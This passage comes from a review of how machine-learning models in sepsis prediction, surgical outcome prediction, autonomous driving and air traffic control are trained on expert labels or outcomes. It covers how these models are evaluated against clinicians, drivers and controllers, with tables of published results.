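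It is less certain how much Epic's model relied on doctors' orders than whether it did. An earlier cut-off also gives the model less information. The median record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. More than half of the fall for Epic's model could therefore come from having less and earlier data. The remaining 0.06 is better evidence that it relied on doctors' orders. Whatever the cause, neither model could pick out patients before their doctors did, which a hospital would need for early warnings.

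Sepsis labels can also depend on whether clinicians suspected an infection. Many researchers use a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires organ damage and a suspected infection. Records seldom state a suspicion, so researchers infer it when staff take a culture and give antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected then counts as a patient without sepsis, and a model that flags this patient is scored as wrong, just as it would be for contradicting a panel. The labelled onset can also be later than the time when clinicians would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. Their average choice was 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model could therefore predict that onset several hours ahead and still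 flag the patient after clinicians would have started antibiotics.

### The same model in different hospitals

Published AUCs for Epic's first model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that spread comes from different scoring rules, as the Michigan table shows, but hospitals also differ. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools pooled three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to factors other than chance. With samples this large, even modest differences between hospitals produce such a high percentage, but it still means that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

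University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A good warning would be most useful in those hospitals. Very ill patients without sepsis may resemble patients with it, which would make it harder to rank patients by risk. A model that relies on orders has a further weakness, because the same order can mean different things in different hospitals. In the Michigan data, 38% of lactate tests came from order sets, standard bundles that a doctor can request together. Where staff request such a bundle routinely, a lactate test is weak evidence of what the doctor suspects. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network had a similar problem at a third hospital.

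Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a different type of model, built from many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had switched to it. They included the test that the first version had failed in Michigan, counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

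| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before Sepsis-3 criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed almost as well when the researchers removed the doctors' orders, so it does not depend on them as the old one apparently did. It also ranked patients better than the old version at every site. Among the sepsis cases it flagged correctly, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order.

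These results are good, but they overstate the model's performance in two ways. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. This removed nearly a third of the sepsis cases in Michigan. The AUCs in the table also use each patient's highest score over the visit, whereas a nurse has to act on the current score. When the researchers tested how well each individual score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

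Tuning did not remove the differences between hospitals either. An alert threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch as many. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than it expected. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own test. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

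### Six surgeons and thirty patients

Few studies compare how well specialists and a model predict outcomes for the same patients. *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (Chowdhury, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) does this for surgery to treat long-term inflammation of the sinuses. Patients rated their symptoms on a 110-point questionnaire before surgery and six months later. The researchers counted an operation as successful if the score improved by at least 8.9 points, the smallest change that patients tend to notice. Six specialists and a small neural network used the same table of facts to predict success or failure for 30 patients.

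| | Correct out of 30 | Accuracy | Failures spotted, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist | 25 | 83.3% | 3 |
| Neural network | 24 | 80.0% | 4 |
| Majority of the six specialists | 23 | 76.7% | 1 |
| Worst specialist | 20 | 66.7% | 2 |
| Predicting success every time | 23 | 76.7% | 0 |

The researchers report that the network beat the specialists' average of 75.6%. It was right for 24 of 30 patients (80%), a lead of between one and two patients. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 63% to 90%, which includes the scores of all six specialists. A rule of predicting success for every patient would have been right for only one fewer patient than the network. On the full test set of 105 patients, that rule would have scored 81%, against 85% for the network.

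The model is meant to identify people who should avoid an operation, so the number of failures it finds is a more useful measure than its accuracy. The network found four of the seven failures, and no specialist found more than three. Seven patients are too few to show that the network is better, but the result justifies a larger study. The selection of patients adds to the uncertainty, because the researchers took the ten cases on which the network was most certain, the ten on which it was least certain and ten in between. The mix of difficulty therefore depended on the network itself. Voting did not help the specialists, probably because, as Chowdhury and colleagues suggest, they tended to misjudge the same patients.

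Even perfect predictions would not show who should have surgery, because every patient in the study had the operation. The data show who improved after it but not who would have improved without it. The network's most important input was the symptom score before surgery. Patients who start with severe symptoms have more room to improve, and people often seek surgery when their symptoms are unusually bad, so some would have got better anyway. In the larger of the study's two patient groups, 217 of the 604 who had surgery did not return at six months, and the researchers had to leave them out. If those patients fared differently from the rest, the network was trained on an unrepresentative sample.

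### Should medical models learn from outcomes?

In *Position*, Shiva Kaul and Anjum Khurshid argue that developers should use outcomes far more than they do. They note that trainee doctors spend years watching what treatments do to patients, whereas medical language models learn about treatment mostly from articles, guidelines and exam questions. Among the general-purpose medical models they surveyed, only small ones trained purely on health records had learned from treatments paired with their outcomes.

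Evaluations of language models on treatment also rarely use patient outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid went through a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and found 789 that were at least nominally about treatment. Of these, 702 took guidelines or human opinion as the right answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable tests of treatment that relied on real outcomes.

In one of Kaul and Khurshid's examples, an 87-year-old woman took diltiazem for her heart, and it made her legs swell. She was also taking furosemide for the swelling, and that drug lowered her potassium. Her doctor recognised this chain of side effects, stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and the swelling went away. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from published sources, it followed the heart-failure guidelines and recommended more furosemide.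 Guidelines do not usually cover side effects that doctors have mistaken for new illnesses. This is a single case, and nobody observed how she would have done on OpenEvidence's plan.

That gap is the main difficulty with using outcomes as labels. Doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome. For example, a drug might halve the risk of death for everyone, but doctors might give it mostly to severely ill patients.

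| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 180 of 900 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All patients | 185 of 1,000 (18.5%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

Patients who took the drug died more often overall because doctors gave it to sicker patients. A model trained on outcomes can find that the drug helps if its data include how ill each patient was. If the doctors judged severity from something that nobody recorded, the model will learn that the drug is harmful, and more records like these will not correct the error. A model trained to copy the doctors would prescribe the drug to the right patients without learning why they need it. In this example, expert labels are safer to train on than outcomes.

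Kaul and Khurshid deal with this mainly through testing. They would train models on long-term patient records, then ask each model to predict the result of a randomised trial that researchers have already run. In such a trial, chance rather than the doctor's judgement decides who gets the treatment, so a model that had wrongly learned that the drug was harmful would fail. This is a good safeguard where a trial exists, but it would only detect the mistake, not repair it, and many treatment decisions have no trial behind them. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that trials can be too small, can exclude typical patients, and measure average effects rather than the effect on one person.

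They also concede that most databases of patient records are not ready for large-scale training, and they expect the shift to take years. They still consider clinicians' judgement the right standard for matters such as empathy and social norms.

Outcomes work better as a target when researchers can observe them whatever the doctor decides, as they can with knee pain. Blocked arteries don't meet that condition, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer needed ECGs, 30-day follow-up and chance differences in which shift patients arrived on to learn something about patients whom doctors had not tested. Where no such chance variation is available, as with patients whose life support is withdrawn after a cardiac arrest, developers may have only experts' guesses to train on.

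## Driving models tested in simulation

Researchers can let a driving model make mistakes in a simulator and count the crashes without hurting anyone. Medical researchers can rarely do this, because they can't rerun a patient's illness under a different treatment.

Researchers test driving models in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the actions a model proposes with what a driver did in a recording, and the model never controls the car. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so each action changes the situation it faces next, and the test can also reveal crashes.

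### Waymo's scaling report

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models on 447,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel of its test cars. The models do not receive camera images. Their input describes the last five seconds: the shape of the road, the traffic lights, and the position, size, direction and speed of nearby road users. From this they predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once, which can include the car itself. The method closely resembles the way a language model predicts text:

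1. The researchers cut each path into short steps and replace each step with a token, a code for one of a fixed set of small displacements. Each example has 176 tokens to predict, or two per second for each of the eight road users.
2. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, using the scene and all the earlier movements.
3. Training raises the probability of the recorded token, using the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues analysed.
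4. To produce a whole path, the model draws one token after another, and each draw becomes part of the input for the next.

The team trained 84 models of different sizes using seven amounts of computing power, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest. The loss roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power reduced it by a similar percentage. The gains shrank somewhat at the largest amounts, possibly because the researchers had too little data or left useful details out of the input. With ten times the computing power, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

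The researchers then gave the models a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and the software picked one close to the others, with an adjustable preference for making progress. The car followed that path until the next one was picked. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and models trained by imitation controlled the rest. The number of failed scenarios also fell as computing power grew.

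A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver. The published results combine all three conditions, two of which measure resemblance to the driver, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that they tested too narrow a range of compute budgets to establish a power law for the driving results.

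Rare situations remain a problem at this scale because most of the data shows uneventful driving, such as going straight. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, so they needed far more data for their size. The researchers suspect this is partly because unusual manoeuvres are so rare in the data. They ask whether a model could learn more from less data if harder scenarios were chosen more often, and they cite an earlier study in which a larger share of rare scenarios improved performance considerably.

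Recordings of other drivers could also help. When the team trained models only on the road users around the Waymo car, ten miles of observed driving reduced the loss about as much as two or three miles of the safety drivers' driving. A company could collect such data more cheaply than demonstrations, although in this test Waymo's own cars recorded all of it.

### Why a better imitator can be a worse driver

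Other teams had found that models that imitate human drivers well do not always drive well. Many of these teams use nuPlan, a public simulator built on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, which gives a closed-loop score from 0 to 100. Causing a collision or leaving the road can reduce a scenario's score to zero. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, safe distances, speed limits and comfort.

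Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, found that learned planners did very well in nuPlan's open-loop test but poorly in the closed-loop ones, where a simple rule-based planner scored highest. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, reported the same mismatch, with a rule-based method more than twenty years old beating all the leading learned planners in their closed-loop tests. Their hybrid of rules and a learned model then won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other entries.

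PDM-Open, one of the planners that Dauner and colleagues developed, shows how a model's results on the two tests can differ. It is a small network that receives only the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent movement. Like the policy that repeats the driver's previous action, it can predict a recording well, but it cannot react to other cars when it drives because it has no information about them. *Sequence of Expert* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a closed-loop score of 54 for PDM-Open, against 93 for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that forecasts the traffic and compares several possible paths.

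Li and colleagues also found the mismatch within a single design, a learned planner called Pluto, which they tested after each of its 25 passes through the training data. Its open-loop score rose steadily and peaked at pass 24. Its closed-loop score fluctuated, and when the other cars could react to Pluto, the best version came from pass 18. The researchers also trained four copies that differed only in their random starting point. On any one type of scenario, the copies' open-loop scores differed by at most about 2 points, but their closed-loop scores often differed by much more, sometimes by over 10.

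The researchers used these differences to improve the driving by letting two copies take turns planning. Out of 1,118 scenarios, one copy of Pluto had collisions in 42 and the other in 43, but when they took turns, they had collisions in 36. Both copies had crashed in 23 of the scenarios when driving alone, and taking turns prevented none of those crashes, just as panels of doctors do not correct the errors their members share.

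Baniodeh and colleagues explain the conflict with their result by noting that earlier studies compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives, while they changed only the scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because the copies of Pluto had the same design, size and training objective. The findings can both hold if closed-loop failures depend partly on imitation error and partly on something else, such as reliance on a shortcut. For example, in 1,000 scenarios, each unit of imitation error might cause 100 failures, and model A's shortcut might cause another 40.

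| | Imitation error | Failures from imitation error | Failures from the shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model A | 2.0 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Small model B | 2.1 | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Large model A | 1.0 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Large model B | 1.1 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

At each size, A imitates better than B but drives worse. Both improve with scale, because scale changes the imitation error far more than the choice between A and B does. A developer can therefore use open-loop results to judge whether more data and computing power are helping, but should not use them to choose between two similar models.

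Driving models may also keep relying on shortcuts when trained on more data. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on increasing amounts of Waymo's public data, some by behaviour cloning and some by trial and error in a simulator. Both kinds had fewer collisions as the data grew, though the cloned models' improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The researchers then removed other vehicles at random. This should have made driving easier, but the models drove worse, which suggests that they had partly relied on irrelevant vehicles.

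Jeon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a network's internal values to predict where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle often appeared in those values too late. When the researchers altered the values to correct the prediction, the car's planned path, as decoded from the network's internal values, became safer. They did not show that the correction would prevent crashes in an actual drive.

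### Work zones

Roadworks are a hard test for a model trained on ordinary driving, because cones can close a lane that is still on the map or send cars onto the wrong side of the road. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) reconstructed work zones in 17 American cities from dashcam videos. They tested five planners in 15-second simulations of these scenes, on which none of the planners had been trained. The planners received the positions of surrounding objects and a map that did not show the temporary layout.

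| Planner | Type | Score, recorded traffic | Collisions | Score, reacting traffic | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.0 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 31.3 | 39.1% |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 40.3 | 6.8% |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 53.0 | 2.2% | 53.7 | 1.8% |
| Pluto with safety rules | Hybrid | 57.5 | 4.7% | 59.7 | 1.6% |

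With recorded traffic, the rule-based planner beat the learned ones by 20 to 35 points. The hybrid scored highest, and its rules more than halved the collision rate of Pluto's network. Among the learned planners, PlanTF made little progress, Diffusion Planner drove aggressively and crashed in about half of its runs, and Pluto made progress but its ride was uncomfortable.

None of the five handled work zones reliably. In a scene from Charlotte, the human driver had briefly entered the opposing lane to pass a boom lift. PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, stopped behind the cones, while Diffusion Planner and the hybrid went into the wrong lane. Removing all moving traffic from the simulations raised most scores only modestly, so the main difficulty was the road layout.

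The scoring also depended on agreement with one driver. Ghosh and colleagues treated only the lanes on the recorded driver's route as drivable, because that was the only route they knew to be safe. A planner that took another safe route would have lost points. When they counted every lane on the map as drivable, all the scores rose and the ranking stayed the same, but the rule-based planner's lead over the best learned one shrank from 20 points to 14.

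### Adding reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise in situations that the human driver never reached, which behaviour cloning does not cover. The model drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for the result, and training makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023) alternates between the two methods. The model learns ordinary driving by imitation, and training with safety-related rewards corrects its driving.

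In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a driving model, rewarding it for staying close to a human driver's recorded path. In each simulation, the other cars repeat their recorded movements while the model drives. At every step, its reward shrinks as its position and speed move away from the human's at the same moment. The tolerance for position is wider at higher speeds. If the car hits something, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's path, the run ends with a penalty.

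The researchers trained the same small network with each of four methods and tested it in nuPlan. One was AIRL, an older method that learns a reward from the demonstrations by training a second network to distinguish the model's driving from human driving.

| Training method | Score, recorded traffic | Score, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL | 51.7 | 58.7 |
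| Waymo's combination | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Reward for staying near the human's path | 90.4 | 86.5 |

Since the network was the same each time, the differences come from the training. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because Canevaro and colleagues ran Waymo's method themselves and used a basic version of behaviour cloning. More complex imitation planners from other teams scored 77 to 83 with reacting traffic, so the new method beat the best of them by about 3 points. On a different set of scenarios with recorded traffic, DriveMLP scored 86, behind Pluto's 90. Canevaro and colleagues left out PDM-Closed because they compared only planners that learn from demonstrations. It scored 92 with reacting traffic when Li and colleagues tested it on the scenarios in the table.

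DriveMLP depends on expert data as much as cloning does, because its reward measures agreement with a human driver, but it measures that agreement in situations the model itself has reached. DAgger also uses situations the model has reached, but it asks an expert for new labels, whereas DriveMLP reuses the old recording. Reusing the recording works only near the recorded path, because further away the human's recorded position at that moment may no longer be a sensible target.

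Training in this way also seems to reduce causal confusion. Diffusion Planner lost nearly 10 points in closed-loop tests when it received extra information about the car's own motion, a failure much like that of the network that learned to brake in response to the brake light. The same kind of information improved DriveMLP. DriveMLP's score also fell much less than Diffusion Planner's when the researchers added random errors to the steering and acceleration. DriveMLP still sometimes overshot turns, braked late and missed gaps in traffic.

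### Widening the demonstrations

Developers can also keep using behaviour cloning but record a wider range of situations. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, did this in three stages in CARLA, a driving simulator. A model trained on about seven minutes of manual driving could follow the road, but roughly one run in ten ended in a collision. Kieto then recorded several hours of more varied driving, and finally wrote a program that went through every starting point on two town maps, identified the possible turns at the next junction, and recorded the simulator's autopilot making them. Each recording began with the car up to 25 cm to the side of its normal position and up to 3 degrees off its normal heading, so the data included small corrections.

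The final model learned from 3.3 hours of this driving. Kieto reports that it then drove for hours without a collision, including on new routes, and could drive in a town it had not trained on. It also sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, although the training data contained no recoveries that large.

The evidence that wider demonstrations caused the improvement is weak, because Kieto watched the runs without logging them and did not compare the three stages in a controlled test. The roads had no other traffic or pedestrians, and the autopilot ignored traffic lights and signs. Even after the effort to balance the turns, 89% of the training data showed straight driving, because each 30-second recording mostly showed the approach to a junction and the road after it.

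Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of new demonstrations more carefully by training PlanTF on their work-zone scenes and running it in closed loop. It made much more progress than it had before this training, but left the drivable area more often and did worse on other safety measures. Its overall score rose only to about that of Diffusion Planner. Training on more cities helped.

They also retrained a model that plans from camera images, using 3,732 work-zone scenes. The average distance between its planned path and the human driver's path over the next four seconds fell from 1.39 to 0.81 metres. This is an open-loop result, so it does not show that the model would get through a work zone safely.

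### Learning without human drivers

In self-play, copies of one policy share simulated roads and learn from the rewards they receive. Researchers at Apple trained a policy this way, without human data, over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), they report that the policy outperformed earlier planners on scenarios recorded from real traffic.

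Good performance in simulation therefore does not require expert demonstrations, at least where researchers can simulate driving on this scale. But people still have to define good driving. Canevaro and colleagues note that GIGAFLOW's rewards, though simple, are rules that its designers wrote. Local customs, such as who gives way on a narrow street, are harder to write down than a rule against collisions, and copies of one policy could settle on customs that human drivers do not share. Recorded human driving also remains useful for testing whether a policy can handle real traffic.

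Self-play may not remove shortcuts either. The models that Jeon and colleagues trained by trial and error had far fewer collisions than their cloned models and covered 99% of the distance to their goals, but they were still among the models that often registered a dangerous vehicle too late.

### What simulators leave out

The other road users in a simulator follow either a recording or a model. Those that follow a recording cannot react to the car under test. If the planner brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it, even though that car's real driver would have slowed down.

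In nuPlan and the work-zone tests, the simulated cars that react to other traffic follow the middle of their lane and adjust their speed to whatever is ahead. They do not negotiate over who goes first or push into a gap. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this may favour rule-based planners, because the traffic and the planner follow similar rules.

Li and colleagues' results show how much scores depend on whether the other traffic is recorded or reacts to the car being tested. When they replayed human drivers' recorded paths as if a planner had produced them, the paths scored 93.5 with recorded traffic and 80.3 with reacting traffic. The score fell because the other cars no longer moved as they had in the recording, and the replayed paths could not adapt. PDM-Closed's score of 92.1 with reacting traffic therefore does not show that it drives better than a person.

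Simulations often idealise sensors too. The planners in nuPlan and in the work-zone tests receive a list of objects and their positions, so they don't have to detect objects themselves, such as a cone in heavy rain. The work-zone videos all came from daytime driving in good weather. The reconstructed scenes could be misaligned with the map by 3 to 9 metres, although the researchers removed scenes in which the human's path scored badly. Kieto's model used simulated camera images, but these contained visible markers showing the route.

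Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully solved the problem of moving planners like theirs from simulation to real roads. Ghosh and colleagues say it is unknown whether the differences they measured between planners would appear on real roads.

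## Air traffic control: tests judged by controllers and instructors

Experienced instructors already grade air traffic control trainees in simulator exams, so researchers can ask the same instructors to grade a machine. Driving simulators, by contrast, usually score a run by formula, and the formula can penalise a safe choice that the human driver did not make.

### Why there is no single right answer

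A controller manages a block of airspace called a sector. They tell pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed so that aircraft stay apart and leave the sector at the height agreed with the next controller. Away from airports, two aircraft must normally be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If they are on course to break both limits at once, the controller has a conflict to solve.

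Most conflicts between aircraft have many solutions. Controllers usually give headings in steps of 5 degrees, so they have 72 directions to choose from, and about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. They can instruct either aircraft or both. Controllers also prefer tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), such preferences are extremely challenging to write into a cost function, the formula that an optimiser minimises.

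One alternative is to infer the cost function from what controllers did. Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) assumed in *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* that a controller chooses a path with a probability proportional to e^(−C), where C is the path's cost, so lower-cost paths are exponentially more likely. For each recorded flight, their program planned its own landing route between the same two points. It then raised the cost of places that only its own route had visited and lowered the cost of places that only the recorded flight had visited. After many flights, its routes resembled real traffic. But this procedure assigns a high cost to places that controllers avoid, whether they do so because of danger or only out of habit.

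### Models trained on recorded actions

Researchers in Singapore trained decision-tree models on six months of position data from aircraft crossing one busy sector. The models predicted what an aircraft would do next from its position, speed and course on entry, the time, and its origin and destination. They were right about climbing, descending or staying level for 99% of flights, about turning for 87% and about speed for 80%. They got all three right for 70%.

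We can learn little from these figures about how controllers solve conflicts. The data contained no instructions, so the researchers inferred them by comparing each aircraft's entry and exit points, and so counted an ordinary descent towards the airport as a controller's action. In a companion model that predicted the rate of climb, whether the flight was landing in Singapore accounted for 82% of the predictive importance. About 86% of the speed actions were increases, so a rule that always predicted an increase might have beaten the 80%. The inputs also described only one aircraft at a time, so the models could not learn how controllers respond when another is in the way.

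In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a network on four months of surveillance data from around Incheon airport in South Korea to predict how all the aircraft would move. They used the network's internal weights to estimate which aircraft influenced which. In their example, one aircraft's weight increased after a shortcut moved it up the landing order. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether these weights match what controllers pay attention to.

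Neither project modelled individual controllers. *Toward Individual-Sensitive Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2020) modelled twelve individual university staff and students, none of them professional controllers. Each participant handled four 20-minute traffic scenarios in which all aircraft flew at the same height. Whenever a participant gave a command, the software saved a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead the aircraft into a conflict. The researchers trained networks on each participant's first three scenarios to predict from these diagrams the commands given in the fourth.

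The predictions had an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.76 for the direction of a command, 0.64 for its size and 0.52 for its type (a heading, a speed or a direct route to the exit). The coefficient is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance level, and it gives no credit for always guessing the most common command.

A model trained on one person's commands sometimes predicted other people's poorly. The first participant's model scored 0.72 on that participant's commands and 0.37 on everyone else's. Other models did about as well on other participants' commands as on those of the person they were trained on. On average, personal models scored 0.08 higher than models trained on the same amount of mixed data, but for two participants they were no better.

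Participants who were more consistent were also easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.75. But for the type and direction of commands, van Rooijen and colleagues measured consistency as the share of a participant's commands that were of the kind they used most. A participant who sensibly varied the solution to suit the conflict would count as inconsistent. Some participants also planned several steps ahead, for example by briefly pointing an aircraft towards a distant one while they dealt with a nearer conflict. The diagram showed only the current moment, so the networks had no access to these plans.

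### Controllers judging their own solutions

Even a perfect model of a controller would be of little use as an adviser if the controller rejected its advice. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested whether controllers would accept such advice, without building a model. They showed controllers their own earlier solutions and presented them as advice from a machine. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment in full.

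Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees, first solved conflicts unaided in two-minute scenarios. A few weeks later they worked through the same scenarios again, this time with advice presented as coming from an automated system. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the entry and exit points, and no controller reported recognising a replay. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's different but safe solution.

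| Source of the advice | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's different solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers therefore rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61). They would still have rejected a quarter of the advice from a learned model that copied each of them perfectly. These rejections don't show that the advice was unsafe, because the researchers had told the controllers that every suggestion would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred.

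Controllers also accepted more than half of the solutions that differed from their own, so acceptance is a weaker standard than agreement. They accepted 75% of all advice in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. Westin suggests that time pressure kept controllers from fully evaluating the advice, which creates a risk of automation bias.

The rejections could mean that controllers solve the same conflict differently from one week to the next, or that they distrust machines. Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined both explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each solved the same right-angled conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. How consistent they were depended on what counted as the same solution. When deciding whether to steer an aircraft in front of the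 other one or behind it, eleven of the fourteen made the same choice at least three times out of four. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right.

Each of the five experienced controllers was consistent about whether to pass in front or behind, but they disagreed with one another about which was better. Westin's later analysis of all the experiments also found that controllers were consistent in their broad strategy but not in details such as the exact heading. The choice between "in front" and "behind" is therefore a more stable target for a model than the exact heading, which partly reflects variation that the controller would not reproduce.

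The test for distrust was inconclusive. The researchers told the experienced controllers that some advice came from a human and some from a machine, and the controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions whatever the source. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The trainees accepted 78% of advice based on their own solutions and 67% of other advice. With only 36 decisions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

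A later project tried to replace the replays with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues had 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden solve 36 conflicts each. That was too little data to train a reliable network for each person, so the researchers built the personal advice from patterns in each controller's solutions. They had enough data to train a network on the whole group, using 720 solutions in the Italian experiment and 1,296 in the Swedish one. A third source of advice was an optimiser that ignored the controllers' preferences. Controllers responded better to the optimiser when the distance it left between aircraft was close to the distance they preferred. An advisory system might therefore gain some acceptance by matching that preference alone.

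All these experiments measured whether controllers liked the advice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn note that matching the controller's choice does not show whether a decision is good, and that an adviser built to match controllers will sometimes reproduce their errors.

### Project Bluebird

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tested two programs with an exam based on the one that British trainees take. Their Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control. One program, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient flight paths that satisfy safety constraints. Neither learned by imitation, so the study tests how to measure an expert standard but gives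 no evidence about how well a learned predictor would meet it.

The exam comes from the first course that new NATS trainees take, which lasts five months and follows the regulator's requirements. Trainees practise on about 30 simulated exercises in a fictional sector and are then graded on exercises they have not seen. The researchers rebuilt the exercises in their own simulator and checked it against flights from the training college. In the three exam exercises, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their original paths, and the researchers checked the remaining aircraft by hand.

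Instructors graded safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake. For each skill, an instructor chose one of four grades, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report giving the evidence. A certified assessor then read the reports from three half-hour runs and decided whether each skill was satisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

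To find out whether instructors apply the same standard, the researchers had at least seven of them independently score each of 19 runs of about half an hour, some by human trainees and some by machines. The mean Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59. This statistic compares the order in which two people rank the runs, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement in ranking across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The two figures are almost the same evidence, because for m instructors who rank every run without ties

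mean Spearman correlation = (m·W − 1) / (m − 1)

With seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives 0.58.

When the researchers shuffled the scores at random many times, the correlations were far lower, so the agreement was not due to chance. Instructors agreed no less consistently on machines than on trainees, which matters because they might have had trouble grading unfamiliar behaviour. Still, with a correlation of 0.59, two instructors can differ considerably. By a standard formula, the average score from seven such instructors would correlate at about 0.91 with the average from another seven. The exam relied on one instructor's observation of each run, with the assessor as a check. The table shows which skills the assessor judged satisfactory.

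| Program and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

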